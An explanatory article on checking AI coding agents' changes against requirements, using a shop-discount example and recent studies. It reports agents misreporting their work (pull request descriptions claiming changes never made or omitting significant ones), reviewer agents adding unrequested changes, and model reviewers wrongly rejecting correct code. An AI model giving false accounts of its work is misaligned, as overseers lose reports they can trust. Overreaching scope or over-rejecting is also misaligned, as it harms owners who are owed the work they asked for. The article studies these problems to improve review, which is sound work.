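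Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof relates a program to a model but doesn't show that the model fits the world. In 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The system's designers hadn't predicted these reflections. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the specification would have left out the moon too.

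Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, similarly argues that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. She also argues that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If so, better proofs would prevent few of these accidents unless producing the proofs also exposed bad requirements.

Smith also pointed out that in 1985 people could verify programs of at most a few hundred lines. People can now verify longer programs, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve his main objection.

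## Comparing the change with the task by reading it

A reviewer who reads the code change alongside the task description can notice a requirement that nobody wrote down and that a test or proof would miss, such as the invoice having to match the price. But the result depends on the reviewer's attention and judgement, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

### The reviewer's procedure

People and models can follow the same four steps:

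1. Restate the task as separate requirements, including those any colleague would assume.
2. Find the code that meets each requirement. It may be in a file the agent didn't edit.
3. List everything the program now does differently, and name the requirement that asks for each difference.
4. Compare the agent's summary with the code, treating the summary as a claim that may be wrong.

It's best to finish the first step before reading the code. A reviewer who starts with the code may assume that whatever it does is what the owner wanted. Models sometimes made this mistake when they were shown a faulty program while writing specifications.

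For the shop, the first two steps give this table:

| Requirement | Source | Candidate A | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% off from 10000 cents upwards | First sentence of the task description | Met: `total` tests `s >= 10000` | Met: `total` calls the new `exceeds` |
| No discount below 10000 | Same sentence, and the existing program | Met | Met |
| A discount line whenever there is a discount | Assumed | Not met: `print_invoice` still calls the old `exceeds` | Met |
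| Shipping as before | Assumed | Met | Not met: `free_shipping(5000)` is now true |

Candidate A's diff looks fine by itself. The reviewer finds the fault only by looking for the code that prints the discount line, which is in `invoice.py`.

The third step exposes the fault in candidate C even if the reviewer never thought of shipping. C changes the result of `exceeds` for every pair of equal numbers, so the reviewer searches for the function's callers and finds `free_shipping`. Free shipping at 50 euros is not among the requirements. If the agent writes "Fixed the discount limit, no other behaviour changes" in its summary, the claim that no other behaviour changes is false.

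### Models that reject correct programs

Testora first observes a difference in behaviour and then shows it to a model. A model that only reads the code has to work out the behaviour, and older models often got this wrong.

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution, and asked whether the solution met the requirement. The models had to answer only yes or no under one prompt, add an explanation under a second, and add both an explanation and a corrected program under a third.

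On HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt, 22.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when it asked for both an explanation and a fix. Between the shortest and longest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 78.0% to 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 59.1% to 53.0%. But on MBPP, another set of problems, asking for an explanation raised Claude's rate from 56.9% to 66.1%.

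All the programs in this study were correct, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In a follow-up, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a faulty one and tested five models. The table gives the two error rates on HumanEval, with faulty programs accepted first and correct programs rejected second:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
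|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

The longest prompt made every model stricter than the shortest one did. The models accepted fewer faulty programs but usually raised many more false alarms.

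Suppose again that 60% of an agent's changes are right. With the verdict-only prompt, a rejection by GPT-4o would raise the probability that a change is wrong from 40% to 71%. With the longest prompt, a rejection would raise it only to 48%, because the model rejects most changes whether they are right or wrong. Acceptance would be strong evidence that a change is right with either prompt, but with the longest one GPT-4o would accept only about 16% of changes.

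These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to current agents. The programs were small and self-contained, and newer models have replaced all five of the models tested. The rates also vary with details of the set-up. With a verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2% in the second.

### Why the models objected

The second study classified 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. Almost half (48.2%) were claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% on a boundary error that didn't exist, and 11.7% on a misreading of the task.

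A model could easily misread the shop's task description. It might mistake the owner's complaint, "An order of exactly 100 euros gets no discount", for a rule and reject candidate D. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer quote the requirement that the code breaks and give an input that demonstrates the fault. A person could then dismiss the objection to D as soon as they saw the quotation.

A model's explanation can also be wrong when its verdict is right. When models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations described the visible symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases, but identified the type of mistake in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the set of problems. A developer should therefore check a model's diagnosis before acting on it.

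### Better prompts and running the proposed fix

The 2025 study tested two other prompts. One had the model list the obligations in the task and then check the code against each of them. The other had it describe what the program should do and, separately, what it does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct HumanEval programs rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the first prompt and to 85.4% with the second. On MBPP, however, listing the obligations lowered its acceptance rate from 63.7% to 48.3%. The study included no faulty programs, so the results don't show whether the models judged more accurately or only became more lenient.

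The 2026 remedy uses the model's own proposed fix. If the model rejects a program, a filter runs both the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o:

- If both pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the original.
- If only the original passes, the fix has broken something, so the filter also accepts the original.
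- If only the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice.

For example, a model might reject candidate D and propose `s > 9999` in place of `s >= 10000`. The two conditions give the same result when `s` is a whole number of cents, so the filter would discard the rejection.

The filter cut false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, averaged over the five models. False acceptances rose slightly for most models, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o. Much of the improvement probably comes from the benchmark's tests, though, and an owner who had such tests could run them on the program directly.

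### Finding bugs in real pull requests

Current review agents can search the whole repository, and they are much better at finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source repositories and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They gave agents that pull request and the repository as it was at the time, without saying that there was a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

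Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7%. But every pull request in the benchmark contained a bug, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agents would object to correct code. The five-comment limit does stop an agent from succeeding by listing every possible suspicion.

Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bug fixes. With other factors held constant, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. Candidate C would therefore be hard, because it is a bug fix and its harmful effect is in a file that the diff doesn't show. The agents could run code but seldom did. Only 9.7% of Opus 5's steps executed anything.

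In two large private repositories, fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the diff, and performance was up to 25.5% lower.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent, Opus 5, would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in the open-source set, but nobody tested them working together. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the pull request was merged and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the missed bugs, which brings the combined total to 82.1%.

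Detection rates were much lower on a different benchmark. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on 584 pull requests with known defects, taken from the history behind SWE-bench issues. The best agent found about a third of the defects, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. An owner would learn more from trying a review agent on a few past bugs in their own project than from either benchmark's average.

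### When a wrong change looks right

A stronger coding agent's errors may be harder to see. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) took patches from 35 agent submissions for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues and asked models, including GPT-6 Sol, whether each patch resolved its issue. The models saw the issue and the patch, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. The models wrongly accepted patches that failed the tests more often when the patches came from more capable agents, even among patches for the same issue.

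Some of the tests are flawed, so a few of these verdicts may have been right. But the pattern is a reason to recheck a model reviewer whenever the coding agent changes, because a reviewer that reliably caught the old agent's mistakes may miss the new agent's.

Running a test can help a reviewer with such cases. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a patch that left out part of the required behaviour. A reviewer who saw only the patch missed the omission, while one who also saw a failing test rejected the patch for the right reason. A vague warning also led a reviewer to reject the patch, but such warnings led reviewers to reject correct patches too.

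In the same study, rejecting a change because it failed a model-written test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one because it passed was right only 30% of the time. A single test covers too little behaviour for a pass to be strong evidence that the change is correct.

### Extracting the rules first

*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes an industrial trial at the car maker NIO in which two separate agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, did the first two steps of the review. The first agent read the requirements for a car's WiFi security, extracted only rules that code could clearly break, and listed contradictory or vague statements separately. The second agent then looked for code that met or broke each rule.

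The first agent reported problems in 75 of the 222 requirement items it analysed. One password policy required capital letters, small letters, digits and special characters, but its own example didn't meet those conditions, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. Another item required the hotspot to switch off when the system was "not in use", without defining the phrase. The code switched it off after inactivity in one part of the system, which may or may not have been the intended meaning.

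The second agent reported eight cases where the code failed a rule or the agent couldn't tell whether it did. The reviewers found no false alarms among the cases they inspected, and one case was a high-priority bug that the developers then fixed. This result is useful because the code had already passed its earlier tests. But Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how many rules or bugs the agents missed, and they didn't compare them with a single agent that did both jobs.

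The list of problems might be the most useful part for the shop. Before anyone reviewed the code, an agent of this kind could ask whether the owner's second sentence is a complaint or a rule.

### When a question becomes an unrequested change

A reviewer's comments can also make a correct change worse. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) added two agents to Claude Code: a reviewer that comments on the work and a critic that challenges those comments. The main agent edits the code only after the two agree on a review.

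One task asked for a new `header_rows` option in the part of the astronomy library Astropy that writes tables as text. Without review, the main agent solved it in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. With review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, neither of which the task required, and the patch failed the hidden tests.

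The reviews still helped overall. Claude Code solved 75.2% of SWE-bench Verified with them and 71.6% without, but with them it used about 4.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. In a Matplotlib task, the critic noticed that the reviewer had put the cause of a fault in the wrong place. The main agent then corrected the function that was deleting some settings, while the two other set-ups tried to restore the settings afterwards and failed.

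Agreement between the two agents was weak evidence on its own. In one review, the critic raised a real bug but backed down when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. Qiu and Gill then required the agents to support or refute each concern with specific lines of code, and the agents' reviews matched human reviewers' comments better than before. Qiu and Gill suggest that the agents also need an explicit rule about scope. An owner can apply such a rule by hand by checking which requirement a comment relates to before acting on it. If there isn't one, the owner can ask whether anyone wants the extra behaviour.

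### The agent's account of its own work

Reviewers often start with the agent's description of the pull request, which may be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406, or 1.7%. They also classified 432 descriptions with a partial or serious mismatch by hand:

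- 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made.
- 22.0% left out significant changes.
- 18.8% were placeholders or generic text.
- The rest fell into five less common types.

The 1.7% is a rough figure because it comes from an automatic score. The score is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent edited the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, the score detected only 55% of the serious mismatches. It could not detect that candidate C's "no other behaviour changes" is false.

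Developers accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406. Developers accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 83%. Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The gap therefore doesn't show how much a bad description lowers the chance that developers accept an otherwise good change.

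A false description can hide a serious problem. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the JavaScript library event-stream. In 2018, a supposedly routine update to the library added code that stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets, and nobody noticed for months.

In their own experiment, the researchers deliberately made some descriptions false and tested whether six open models could detect them. The models flagged 86% of the false descriptions on average, but also 36% of the accurate ones. They detected wrong file names easily but had much more difficulty with wrong statements of the change's purpose.

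It is less clear how much a description misleads a model reviewer. Yang and colleagues found cases where review agents trusted a misleading description or code comment. But in a randomised test, Li found that showing models the coding agent's final message did not measurably change how often they accepted failed patches.

### Asking the agent for better evidence

An owner can also tell the agent what evidence to return. In the delegation-contract pilot, Schmalbach compared ordinary requests with explicit contracts that set out the goal, limits, acceptance criteria and required evidence. All 64 runs produced correct changes within their permitted files. Three model reviewers scored each result without knowing which kind of instruction the agent had received.

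| | Ordinary request | Explicit contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for evidence, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Reports that list changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that state known limitations | 0% | 80% |

The evidence score rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. Runs with contracts used 13% more tokens and took 38% more time. No agent listed the remaining risks under either kind of instruction, but all four did in extra runs where a template required it.

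The contracts improved the reports but not the code, which was already correct. Because there were no wrong changes to catch, the pilot can't show whether better reports help a reviewer catch them. The reviewers were models from the same family as the agents, and people might value the extra evidence differently.

More evidence also means more claims to check. One report said that four authentication tests had failed before the fix, when only two had, and two of the three reviewers noticed the mistake.

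The shop's owner could require the agent to list every caller of each function it edits and say whether that caller's behaviour changes. For candidate C, the list would have to include `free_shipping`. Even if the agent wrongly said that `free_shipping` behaved the same as before, the owner would know to check it.

### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers judge more than whether a change does the task. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified issues. They worked on GitHub, weren't told who or what had written each change, and decided whether they would merge it.

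They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers' standards vary, so METR used this as a baseline:

```
adjusted merge rate = share of AI-written changes accepted ÷ 0.68
```

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests, and the unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below. Both calculations counted changes that had failed the tests as rejected.

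The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The shop has an example of each:

| Reason for rejection | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| The change doesn't resolve the issue or has a bug | Candidate A, with its missing discount line |
| The change breaks other code | Candidate C, with its new shipping rule |
| The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | The rewrite of `exceeds` that treats 10000 as a special case |

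Only the first two reasons mean that the program behaves wrongly, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate of how many passing changes were semantically incorrect. The mix of reasons differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the main change was fewer failed tests and more complaints about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

These agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes.

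The adjustment is also imperfect, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes and they worked without their usual automated checks. But experienced maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes, all of which their own projects had once accepted, and that result is informative in itself.

### What reading adds and what it costs

A reader would object to the special-case rewrite of `exceeds` because it is confusing, even though it passes the tests and meets the specification. Yang and colleagues found that people were better than agents at catching this kind of maintenance problem, while agents were better at catching severe bugs.

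A model's review of the shop would be cheap to run, but somebody has to read the comments and decide which ones matter, so model reviews don't necessarily save people time. In an earlier controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, they helped expert developers find more minor problems but didn't increase the number of serious problems found, and the developers took just as long.

Directing people to the parts of a change that most need attention can save time. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Rigby, 2026) presents a system that infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent, describes the code change in words, and measures how far the two diverge. It also ranks the parts of the diff by how much they need human scrutiny. Its divergence scores agreed closely with human judgements, and using them in a trial reduced mismatches between code and intent by a further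 5.8 points. Rigby also reports that nobody has traced a defect to the changes that developers reviewed themselves with the system, but this is weaker evidence because some defects take a long time to appear.

Ranking the diff wouldn't be enough for candidates A and C, because the lines that reveal their faults are in `invoice.py` and `shipping.py`, which neither diff includes. The reviewer has to open those files too. That takes a minute in a shop program with three files, but in a large project a function may have hundreds of callers, and the reviewer has to choose which ones to read.
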